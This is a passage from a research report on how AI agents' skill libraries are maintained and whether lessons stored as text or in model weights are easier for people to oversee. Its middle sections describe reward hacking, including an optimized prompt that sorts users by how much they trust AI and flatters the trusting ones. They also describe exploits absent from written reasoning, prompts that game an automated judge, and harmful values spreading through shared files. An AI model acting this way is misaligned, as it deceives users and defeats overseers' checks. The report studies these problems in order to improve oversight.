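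Direct evidence about human oversight is rare in this field, and this evidence is modest. Yan and colleagues do not claim that SkillLens led to better skills. The large difference in confidence came with almost no difference in the quality of the evidence, and confidence alone could make a reviewer less careful. The participants also had 100 questions with known answers, but an office has no such questions for its rule about disputes.

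### How people maintain skills in practice

Many skills get no maintenance. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared skills from a public registry with those in 5,876 software projects. It found 2,462 software-engineering skills that projects had apparently copied from the registry, about three-quarters of them almost word for word.

Projects never updated 53% of the copies after adopting them. In 40.2% of those cases, the original had since changed, so about 520 projects had copies that lacked available changes. The office's copy of its bookkeeping skill could likewise keep a fault that the vendor had fixed in the original. Projects were more likely to update skills with no match in the registry, and updated 60.8% of them at least once.

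Neglect is not the only reason a skill goes without updates. Some skills work well as they are, and some of the copies may have been only weeks or months old when the study ended in May 2026. But an outdated skill is riskier than an outdated manual, because an agent may carry out wrong instructions that a person might have noticed.

Gao and colleagues also examined 444 skills that people had edited. In those without a registry match, additions outnumbered removals by about six to one, so reviewers have more to read each year. People seldom changed the instructions for handling failures. They changed the instructions for dealing with users, which often cover when to ask for permission, in fewer than 2% of the edited skills. If the first author of a debt-collection skill forgets to require the clerk's approval, the people who copy it may never add that step.

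### Skills with testable claims

Automated methods can do some of the maintenance. The four described here were tested on task success, but not on whether they help people oversee an agent better.

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-V*, give each skill a checklist that a program can apply to the record of a run. The checklist states when the skill applies and what the agent should visibly do if it follows the skill. Each skill also has a procedure, a statement of its purpose and a version history. The system revises a skill as follows:

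1. The agent does a batch of tasks, and the environment reports whether each one succeeded.
2. A program applies the checklists to the agent's actions and their results. It ignores the model's reasoning, so an action that the agent only planned doesn't count.
3. The system looks for disagreements. If a run passes the checklist but the task fails, the checklist may be too loose. If a run fails the checklist but the task succeeds, it may be too strict.
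4. A language model proposes a revision. It has to copy the skill's protected requirements exactly.
5. A program applies the old and new checklists to saved runs. The new one may not disagree with the outcomes more often or reject a larger share of the successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, may not fall.
6. If the revision passes, the system saves it as a new version. Otherwise the old version stays.

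One checklist passed a run in which the agent had collected only one of the two objects the task required. The revised checklist counts the objects. Another checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a loop and rejected a successful run, so its revision requires three. This revision still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs used to test it, but the system accepted it because it was better than the old one. Passing this test therefore shows only that a revision is no worse than the old checklist on past runs.

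Ma and colleagues made the cleanest measurement of the library's effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They trained a model alongside the library, then froze the model's weights and changed only the library. The agent succeeded on 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one.

With the test on saved runs removed, the system made 46 revisions, nine of which were worse on at least one measure than the version they replaced. With the test, it made ten, and none was worse. Task success was 75.0% without the test and 95.3% with it, but the test probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The full system's model did better than 75.0% even without any skills, so the two versions of the system had evidently trained models of different quality.

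The test also covers only part of the library's growth. The library gained 150 new skills during training, and the agent could use each one immediately, before it had a tested checklist. The system has no way to delete a skill.

The bigger problem for the office is the definition of success. Suppose a task counts as successful when the customer pays. Some customers who dispute an invoice will still pay after a reminder. The checklist for the dispute rule rejects those runs even though the tasks succeed, so Skill-V would treat the checklist as too strict and could relax it or narrow the cases in which the rule applies. Revisions have to copy the sentence that bans reminders, so a clerk who read only that sentence would not notice the change.

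### Maintaining a library like software

*SkillOps* applies fixed rules to the whole library between tasks. It describes each skill by what it needs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result, and its known failures. It scores each skill on five points: how often agents use it successfully, whether it has duplicates, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it has a check. Depending on the scores, it merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, adds missing checks, or adds a small converter between skills that don't fit together. It can also retire a little-used skill if a duplicate exists.

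SkillOps can also pass risk from one skill to those that depend on it:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{own}}(s) + \alpha \max_{p} R(p)$$

Here p ranges over the skills that s depends on, and α sets how much their risk counts. If send_reminder() has a risk of 0.8, the late-fee skill's own risk is 0.1, and α is 0.5, the late-fee skill's risk rises to 0.45. A reviewer might then check the late-fee skill before anyone complains about it. In the experiments, switching this feature off lowered task success by only half a point.

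When seven other agents used a library that SkillOps had cleaned, their success rates on household tasks rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The gain was larger within the complete SkillOps agent, which succeeded on 79.5% of tasks with maintenance and 71.9% without it. Applying the rules to 2,000 skills takes less than a second. But they can miss duplicate skills that are worded differently, and they can't check whether a skill does what the clerk wants.

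### From a suspicious action to the text behind it

Programmers can locate bugs by comparing the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. This doesn't work directly for written skills, because the agent loads a whole file and nobody can observe which sentences it follows. SkillMorph, the system described in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, compares the agent's actions instead.

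1. The agent does each task three times, and a language model turns the records into comparable lists of actions and results.
2. For each action, the system counts the runs that provide evidence against it and the runs that provide evidence for it. If an action caused an error, that counts against it even if the agent recovered and finished the task.
3. The system gives each action a suspicion score and selects the ten highest.
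4. For each of these actions, a language model checks which skills and files the agent had read, narrows the search to particular lines, and writes down why those lines may be responsible.
5. The model proposes edits, sometimes to several files at once. The system drops weak or conflicting proposals, applies the rest and starts again.

Leaving out an adjustment for changes since the previous round, the score is

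$$s(a) = \frac{N^-}{\sqrt{F\,(N^- + N^+)}}$$

where N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of runs with evidence against and for action a, and F is the number of runs with evidence against any action. Suppose the office has 30 runs, ten of which went wrong.

| Action | Runs against it | Runs for it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the invoice | 10 | 20 | 0.58 |
| Sends a reminder without checking for a dispute | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |
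| Misspells the customer's name | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

Opening the invoice scores lower than the unchecked reminder because the agent also opens the invoice when all goes well. The misspelling scores low because it happened only once.

SkillMorph raised the share of successful runs from 75.4% with the original skills to 92.2% on software tasks it had not learned from. Of 490 tasks, 126 improved and nine got worse, while the four competing methods each made between 26 and 49 worse. A version that skipped step 4, finding the responsible lines, still reached about 87%, so that step accounts for roughly five points of the 17-point gain. Higher task success is only indirect evidence that the system found the right lines.

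SkillMorph's written reasons could help a human reviewer, although the experiments did not test this. A team that develops low-level programs for AI chips accepted all six sets of skill edits that SkillMorph's developers submitted. The team evidently found the edits useful, but their acceptance doesn't show whether the team would have caught harmful ones.

### Rules for editing, adding or skipping

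*SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether an experience should change the library at all. Its system, SkillsVote, divides each run into subtasks with one goal, one way to judge the result and at most one relevant skill. For each subtask, it records how good the evidence of success is, whether the result came from the skill or from the agent's own exploration, and whether the agent discovered anything reusable.

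The system can change the library only after a subtask succeeds and produces a reusable discovery. If the discovery extends a skill the agent used, the system makes the smallest edit that covers it, and if the discovery is a separate ability, the system adds a new skill. It changes nothing if the evidence is weak or the library already covers the point.

Liu and colleagues tested SkillsVote with three models on two coding benchmarks, starting from an empty library. Task success was 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with no skills. The smaller gains could be due to chance, and GPT-5.2's success rate on the hardest terminal tasks fell from 40.7% to 34.0%. A simpler method that turned finished runs into skills without SkillsVote's rules improved results in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and worsened them in the other three, so the rules may mainly prevent skills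 from doing harm.

The restriction to successes suits lessons an agent draws for itself better than it suits corrections. The reminder to Harlow was a failure, so it could not change the library by itself. SkillsVote could not add the user's rule until the agent had handled a dispute well, even though the user had already stated it.

### A workflow in which a person approves each edit

Warp, which makes software for developers, uses people's comments more directly. Segner (2026) describes the process in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, a post on the blog of Anthropic, whose models Warp uses. One of Warp's agents sorts incoming bug reports and requests by labeling them.

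1. The agent reads its skill and labels a new report. In the example, it left out the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start planning the work.
2. A maintainer noticed and commented on the report itself, explaining which label was missing and why.
3. A second agent, which runs on a schedule, collected recent comments and compared them with what the first agent had done.
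4. It proposed the smallest edit to the skill that would cover the comment, with a description of the feedback behind it.
5. A person reviews the proposal and can approve it. After that, the first agent uses the new version.

Warp uses the same process for agents that review code and write specifications. It recommends assuming that some feedback will be wrong, limiting whose feedback counts, and keeping a person involved in either filtering the comments or approving the edit. The article includes no measurements of how well the edits work or how many bad ones reviewers catch. Both companies have a commercial interest in the approach.

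The workflow preserves the reason for a change well because it keeps the comment, edit and approval together. Reviewers can see which words changed, but they may not be able to predict how the agent will respond. Warp also recommends writing principles instead of detailed rules, which may help an agent with new cases but leaves more to the model's interpretation. The clerk's office could use the same process, but it should attach a few test runs to each proposal, including runs on cases that already worked.

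### Reviews take time, and tests miss cases

Reviewing takes more time as the agent learns faster. People using SkillLens needed a median of 26 minutes to investigate, revise and test one change. Approving someone else's edit should be quicker, but at ten minutes each, 60 edits a week would still take ten hours. Skills can also interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the library, from 45 pairs with ten skills to 4,950 with 100.

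The office could have the clerk review only edits that affect what customers receive or who can see their data, and rely on automatic tests for the rest. Some harmful edits would still get through, because Tank and Nama's study suggests that even a small change to a skill's description can affect tasks for which the agent never opens the skill.

Automatic tests cover only the cases that someone thought of or that happened to occur. In the earlier example, 2% of invoices were both imported and disputed. A test on 50 randomly chosen invoices would include none of these about 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the saved cases all date from before the office changed its accounting software, they include no imported invoices, however many the office tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Skill-V's saved runs can likewise become unreliable as a guide when the environment changes.

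### What rollback does not undo

Restoring an old version of a file takes seconds if the office has kept it. But if someone discovers the faulty default in send_reminder() after six weeks, at ten wrong reminders a month, about 15 customers have already received one. Rollback can prevent further wrong reminders, but it can't recall the emails, return money that a customer paid under pressure, or take back a file that the agent sent to a debt collector. Automatic removal can't undo earlier harm either. SafeEvolve, for example, removes most harmful skills only after their second harmful use.

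The agent changed send_reminder() because the function crashed on imported invoices, so restoring the old version also brings back the crash. A crash is safer than a wrong reminder, but the office still needs a proper repair. If the office restores the whole library, it also loses every good edit from the past six weeks. If it restores only the one function, rules that the agent derived from its records during those weeks may remain.

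Restoring a library's old files doesn't guarantee the old behavior if the office has since changed models. To return to a known state, the office has to record which model, tools and settings it used with each version of the library.

The fourth premise therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do before someone discovers its mistakes. If it only drafts reminders for the clerk to send, the clerk can catch a fault before a customer sees it. If it sends them itself, the office can hold each email for an hour or try a new version of a skill on a few customers first. The office should also log which version of each skill was used for every email, so that when someone finds a fault, the clerk can look up the 15 customers and call them.

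## How oversight differs when lessons go into text and code or into weights

The clerk can use a log of skill versions to trace what the library contributed to a bad email, but not what the model contributed. A newly trained model might read the rule about disputed invoices, hold back the reminder, and phone the customer instead, even though nobody has changed a file and the library still passes every check.

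The fifth premise is that the important lessons are not hidden in the weights. One way to test this is to give a model a reward with a known flaw, teach it once through text and once through weight updates, and see which method leaves a readable record of what the model learned.

### Exploits that leave no written trace

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to favor outputs that score well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers often look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

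Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, point out several gaps in that check. Some models answer without writing any reasoning. Models that write reasoning can still make quick judgments, such as whether to flatter a user, without mentioning them. Reviewers see the reasoning for one task at a time, so they may never see a strategy that the model uses only in rare cases. If they find an exploit, they cannot directly edit it out of the weights.

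Biddulph and Carroll's alternative is to put the lessons into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

### Learning by rewriting instructions

They used a method from *GEPA* (2025), whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. In outline, it works like this:

1. It starts with a simple system prompt for the executor, the model that will do the tasks.
2. The executor attempts many training examples, and a reward function scores each attempt.
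3. A second model, the optimizer, reads the examples, the responses and the scores, and proposes a better prompt.
4. The cycle repeats, and the method keeps the prompts that score best.

*KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that can run GEPA, adds that the optimizer reads the whole record of an attempt, including tool calls, instead of only the final answer. GEPA also keeps a varied set of prompts and combines their lessons. In the office, one prompt might handle disputes well and another partial payments. Choosing only the prompt with the best average would discard one of those lessons.

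*GEPA* argues that more can be learned per attempt from a written record than from a score. A score of zero shows only that an attempt failed, while the record may contain an error message that explains why. Because the executor's weights never change, these lessons can reach it only through the prompt.

### Three rewards with a flaw in them

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments in which the reward encouraged something undesirable.

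| Environment | The task | What the reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas, given notes on how each has treated AI advice before | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with skeptical ones |
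| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", then critique the links | Insisting that the links are fine, because the grader reads the critique and may reject links with admitted flaws |

Researchers compared optimized prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the reward at similar rates. They checked whether the text of the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. In all three environments, prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it in "a significant majority of cases", while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

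One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy gave the model the entire procedure. The model was to search the user's history for signs of skepticism, such as consulting doctors or lawyers, and signs of blind trust, such as acting on advice without review. It was then to debunk a skeptical user's suspicion but confirm a trusting user's suspicion. In their reasoning, the trained models only sometimes wrote that they did not believe the user, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time could easily miss that difference in treatment.

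The choice of environments favored the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, which tends to show up in the written reasoning, so the gap would probably be smaller there. Even in the environments they chose, some prompts that didn't describe the exploit still led the model to use it often.

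Other researchers have found unplanned strategies by reading GEPA's prompts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a model was supposed to be able to get information through a designated channel. Some optimized prompts instead taught it to predict what it needed from visible features of the task, so it could make good decisions without the channel.

### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

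Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit and keep the rest. The flawed reward generally fell, performance on the real goal rose, and the models exploited the flaw less often. In the sycophancy example, the cleaned prompt no longer included instructions to sort users by trust, but it kept the instructions to cite psychology and give professional-sounding advice.

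Weights offer no comparable line to delete. But deleting a line works only if the reader recognizes it as harmful, and some harmful lines look like advice on style. After the main description of an exploit was gone, remnants sometimes continued to encourage it:

- Examples of the unwanted behavior can teach it without any explanation.
- In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. Telling the model that it was a logic engine built to interact with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often.
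- In Targeted Sycophancy, telling the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

In these cases, the models still exploited the reward, but less than before. The effect resembles the one in *The Regression Tax*, where skill descriptions changed the agent's answers even though it never opened the skills.

Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch such remnants, since each optimization run produces only one prompt to read. They also developed a way to remove instructions that don't contribute to the reward, which leaves less to review. A library with hundreds of skills would take far more work to check, and a remnant in one file might matter only in combination with another.

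### Habits that no file mentions

A more serious limit came up in an early version of Word Chain. The instructions asked the model to judge its links with a ruthlessly critical eye, but it often skipped the critique even before any optimization. Since the model already did what the reward favored, the optimizer didn't need to write an instruction for it. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand the critique more forcefully before they could use the environment to study the effects of optimizing for the reward.

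The office faces the same problem if the developer's training left its model with a habit of pressing customers. The library records only what the agent has learned since the office began using it, so the habit won't appear there, and reading the library can't replace testing the model.

The experiments also covered only system prompts. Biddulph and Carroll expect similar benefits from optimizing scaffolds, which are programs that prompt a model one or more times to complete a task. This makes it plausible that the benefits extend to code libraries, but they did not test that. Optimized text can also be unreadable, since some methods other than GEPA can produce random-looking strings that steer a model. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimizer to write that way.

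### How much learning fits into text

In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. This suggests that searching through prompts finds fewer strategies, though a lower score is not bad in itself because the reward was flawed. GEPA makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, and some strategies may be hard to put into words.

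Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA examples from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. The examples helped even when they left out that model's reasoning. The same technique could translate some of what a model has stored in its weights into text people can read.

But such translations can go wrong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tried to recover hidden lessons from training data as prompts. The researchers had selected some of the data using an instruction to be extremely sycophantic. For one small model, three attempts to recover that lesson scored 1.0, 0.0 and 0.9. The attempt that scored 0.0 produced a prompt to make mean remarks, so an overseer who had only that prompt would have looked for the wrong fault.

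GEPA's own comparison is more favorable to text. Its full title states that evolving prompts "can outperform" reinforcement learning. *Steering without retraining*, a history of such methods, describes GEPA as matching reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

Results elsewhere vary by task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares several studies and finds advantages both to storing lessons in text and code and to training them into weights. He warns against a general ranking because the studies also differ in their models, in how they measure computation, and in how much information the feedback contains. An office has few corrections, so methods that need fewer attempts suit it better. One remark about Harlow is enough to write a rule but provides very little data for reinforcement learning.

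Lessons stored as text can also exploit a flawed score. In a system that Wahi cites, a prompt change raised an automatic judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt imitated the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Anyone could read the change, but a reviewer might well have mistaken it for an improvement in style.

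### Readable and bounded updates

If an agent's weights kept changing after release, the developer's test results would gradually stop applying to the agent in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who push back when a model refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less, without anyone attacking it. Its safety training is stored in the same weights that change as it learns, and nothing prevents that training from being overwritten.

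The 2026 essay on agents that keep learning after release, which supplied the safety argument for legible learning, compares such learning to what happens to people on the job. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent that learns from whether customers pay could likewise become more aggressive. According to the essay, such changes are less dangerous if updates are readable and there is a limit on how far they can move the agent from the version that developers tested.

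A limit on behavior is different from a limit on the size of an edit. Wahi gives a formula for what a limit on behavior would achieve:

$$|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

Here g is the average amount by which a score overstates the true quality of the agent's work, and M is the width of the range of the score's errors. The distance d, called the KL divergence, is zero if the agent responds exactly as before and grows as it favors responses that used to be rare. If the score and the true quality both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. With d = 0.02, g can then change by at most 2 × √(0.02/2) = 0.2.

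The formula doesn't guarantee that the agent improves, and nobody can work out d from the length of an edit. Replacing "never" with "always" in the rule about disputed invoices changes one word and reverses what the agent does. People can therefore read a library's edits without being able to bound their effects in this way. As a safeguard, they can instead empty the library, which restores the version of the agent that developers tested, as long as the weights and tools are unchanged.

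### Learning that may not fit into files

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that text could support what he calls open-ended continual learning. By this he means inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on them, without human input. His example is what humanity has done since 30,000 BC. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material that resembles nothing in their training data.
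2. An agent that kept centuries of new ideas only in its context window would face an extreme version of this problem.
3. The new ideas would therefore have to go into the weights, in one update after another, until these updates made up almost all of the training data.
4. The updates would need some standard of success. Training toward that standard would dilute the good behavior the model started with and favor ruthless pursuit of the standard.

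Byrnes thinks language models cannot learn in this way at all, and the last two steps apply if he is wrong. In the same discussion, another researcher agreed that weight updates are probably needed but questioned the fourth step. This researcher suggested that developers could keep training the model's character as it learns, and that its existing values could shape what it takes from new experience.

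The disagreement matters less for an agent that learns one firm's customers and rules, which is far from open-ended learning, than for research agents. The essay acknowledges that some of the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research, could require unbounded changes to the weights, and says companies might keep such agents mostly internal. The fifth premise would fail by design for these agents. One suggestion is to put the updates that matter most for safety into prompts and the rest into weights, but this is still an idea for future research.

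### How values could spread through shared files

Text also has a disadvantage that weights lack, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. Several agents working on the same job may already share one file of instructions. Suppose the office runs five agents, and one writes in the shared notes that customers who complain usually pay after a third reminder. The other four then start from that conclusion without having seen the evidence for it.

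The essay argues that some values would have an advantage in this process, because only an agent that wants lasting influence has a reason to write its aims where later agents will read them. So far this is an argument, not an experimental result. The closest evidence in this report is skill misevolution, in which a saved procedure led an agent to cause harm in a new session, but that experiment followed a single agent.

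Shared memory that people can't read is still the greater concern in the essay, because values could spread through it unnoticed. With text, the office can at least require approval for anything an agent adds to the shared notes, and let each agent keep separate notes.

### Training a model to use its own library

So far, the comparison has treated text and weights as alternatives, but some systems change both. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, describe SAGE, which trains a model to write and reuse functions. The model first learns to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then does two similar tasks in a row and can use functions from the first task in the second. The rewards are

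$$R_1 = r_1 + u\,s_1 s_2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = r_2 + u\,s_2$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the ordinary scores for the two tasks, s₁ and s₂ are 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if the second task uses a function from the first. If both tasks succeed and the model reuses a function, each reward is 2 instead of 1. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for writing down everything it has learned.

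SAGE's developers tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, with similar tasks grouped in threes. They also ran the model with an empty library, which shows how much it had learned outside the library.

| Stage of training | Tasks solved with library | With library empty | Groups fully solved with library | With library empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.7% | 34.7% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
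| After imitation | 55.2% | 54.8% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| After SAGE | 72.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% | 54.8% |

Training raised the share of tasks solved by 41.3 percentage points, and emptying the library lowered it by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. The library helped the agent solve all three tasks in a group, and it cut the average number of steps per task from 16.0 to 12.1. But an overseer who emptied the library to reset this agent would leave most of what it had learned in place.

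These results show that an agent can have a working, readable library that accounts for very little of its improvement in solving tasks, but they come from one benchmark and a model released in 2024. The lessons were also about using apps competently, so the experiment doesn't show whether preferences would end up in the weights in the same way.

### Updates that change what a skill does

Training can also change the effect of a skill that nobody has edited. In *Before the Next Rollout*, Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured a skill's usefulness by how much better an agent did with it than with a version stripped of task-specific guidance. They then trained a small model further and measured the same skills again. Across six benchmarks, 58 of 138 skills (42%) had become less useful, with the share on individual benchmarks ranging from 32.0% to 54.5%.

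That share is weak evidence by itself, because random variation alone would make about half of the skills appear to decline. But the researchers could also predict whether a skill had become more or less useful from how the update had changed the model's responses to it. Given one skill of each kind, their method ranked them correctly about 80% of the time on average, which it could not do if the changes were only noise.

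A skill's measured usefulness may decline because the model has absorbed its lesson, and deleting the skill will then no longer remove the behavior. It may also decline because the skill now misleads the model, in which case deleting it will help. The measure doesn't distinguish these cases. The prediction method also needs access to the model before and after the update, which an office that rents its model from a developer will rarely have.

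The office can still run a simpler test each time the developer changes the model, by running the same saved cases with the full library and with an empty one. Suppose that with an empty library, the old model never phones a customer who disputes an invoice, but the new one does in eight of 20 cases. The change then very probably came from the weights, and the office knows it needs a rule about phone calls. The test finds only habits that the saved cases trigger.

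### Moving skills from files into weights

Some researchers want to move lessons out of the library and into the model's weights. *SKILL0* (2026) shows the model skills during training and has it work without them afterward. It argues that retrieval can bring in misleading guidance, and that a model following a skill in its prompt hasn't learned it. *SIRI* (2026) trains the model to repeat actions it took with a skill's help, using only runs in which the skill improved the result, and then discards the library.

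Training lessons into the weights would avoid some of the failures described earlier, such as agents that never load a needed skill, but people would lose the readable copy they could have corrected. *SkillCore* (2026) trains reusable procedures into the weights and keeps skills for particular tasks as text. In the office example, the general method for chasing late payments could go into the weights, and the rule about disputes could stay in a file. People could still edit the rule, but they could no longer read the procedure it is meant to limit.

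Moving a lesson from text into weights can also leave a model referring to text that is no longer there. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on runs made with a skill, then removed the skill. The models still referred to it in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. A reviewer who looked up the file an agent had cited would find nothing. Their own training method reduced such references by 72.5% to 94.6% while preserving task success. Having fewer of these references makes the agent's explanations less confusing, but it may also remove a clue that the lesson is still in the weights.

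Text used during training can also limit which habits persist once that text is removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added an instruction that pointed to a loophole during training and removed it for testing. Two models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. A library entry with similar wording might bring the habit back, but the experiment did not test this.

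### Library and weights compared

The fifth premise is most likely to hold when the weights stay frozen, because everything the agent learns on the job then has to go into files. It is least likely to hold when training changes the model alongside the library. The table compares storing lessons in text and code with storing them in weights on six points. "Experiment" marks claims supported by at least one direct test, often on a single benchmark, and "argument" marks claims that rest on reasoning or expert judgment.

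| | Library of text and code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | **Experiment:** most optimized prompts that led to frequent exploitation described it. **Argument:** code libraries should have the same advantage. | **Experiment:** models trained on the same flawed rewards mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning. |
| Reach | **Experiment:** agents often fail to load a skill, and in the TellOnce tests they broke almost half of the preferences even with every rule in view. | **Experiment:** SAGE's model kept nearly all of its gain in task success with an empty library. |
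| Precision | **Experiment:** added rules mostly affected the tasks that needed them, but descriptions of skills can change other tasks. | **Argument:** changing one lesson risks side effects on others, because they share the same weights. |
| Removal | **Experiment:** deleting instructions reduced exploitation, but remnants sometimes kept part of it alive. | **Argument:** nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably. |
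| Performance | **Experiment:** GEPA matched reinforcement learning with far fewer attempts on some tasks. | **Experiment:** reinforcement learning earned more reward than any prompt in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments. |
| Portability | **Experiment:** many plain rules worked with other models, but a skill optimized for one model badly hurt another. **Argument:** easy copying also helps bad values spread. | **Argument:** a new model has to learn the lesson again through training. |
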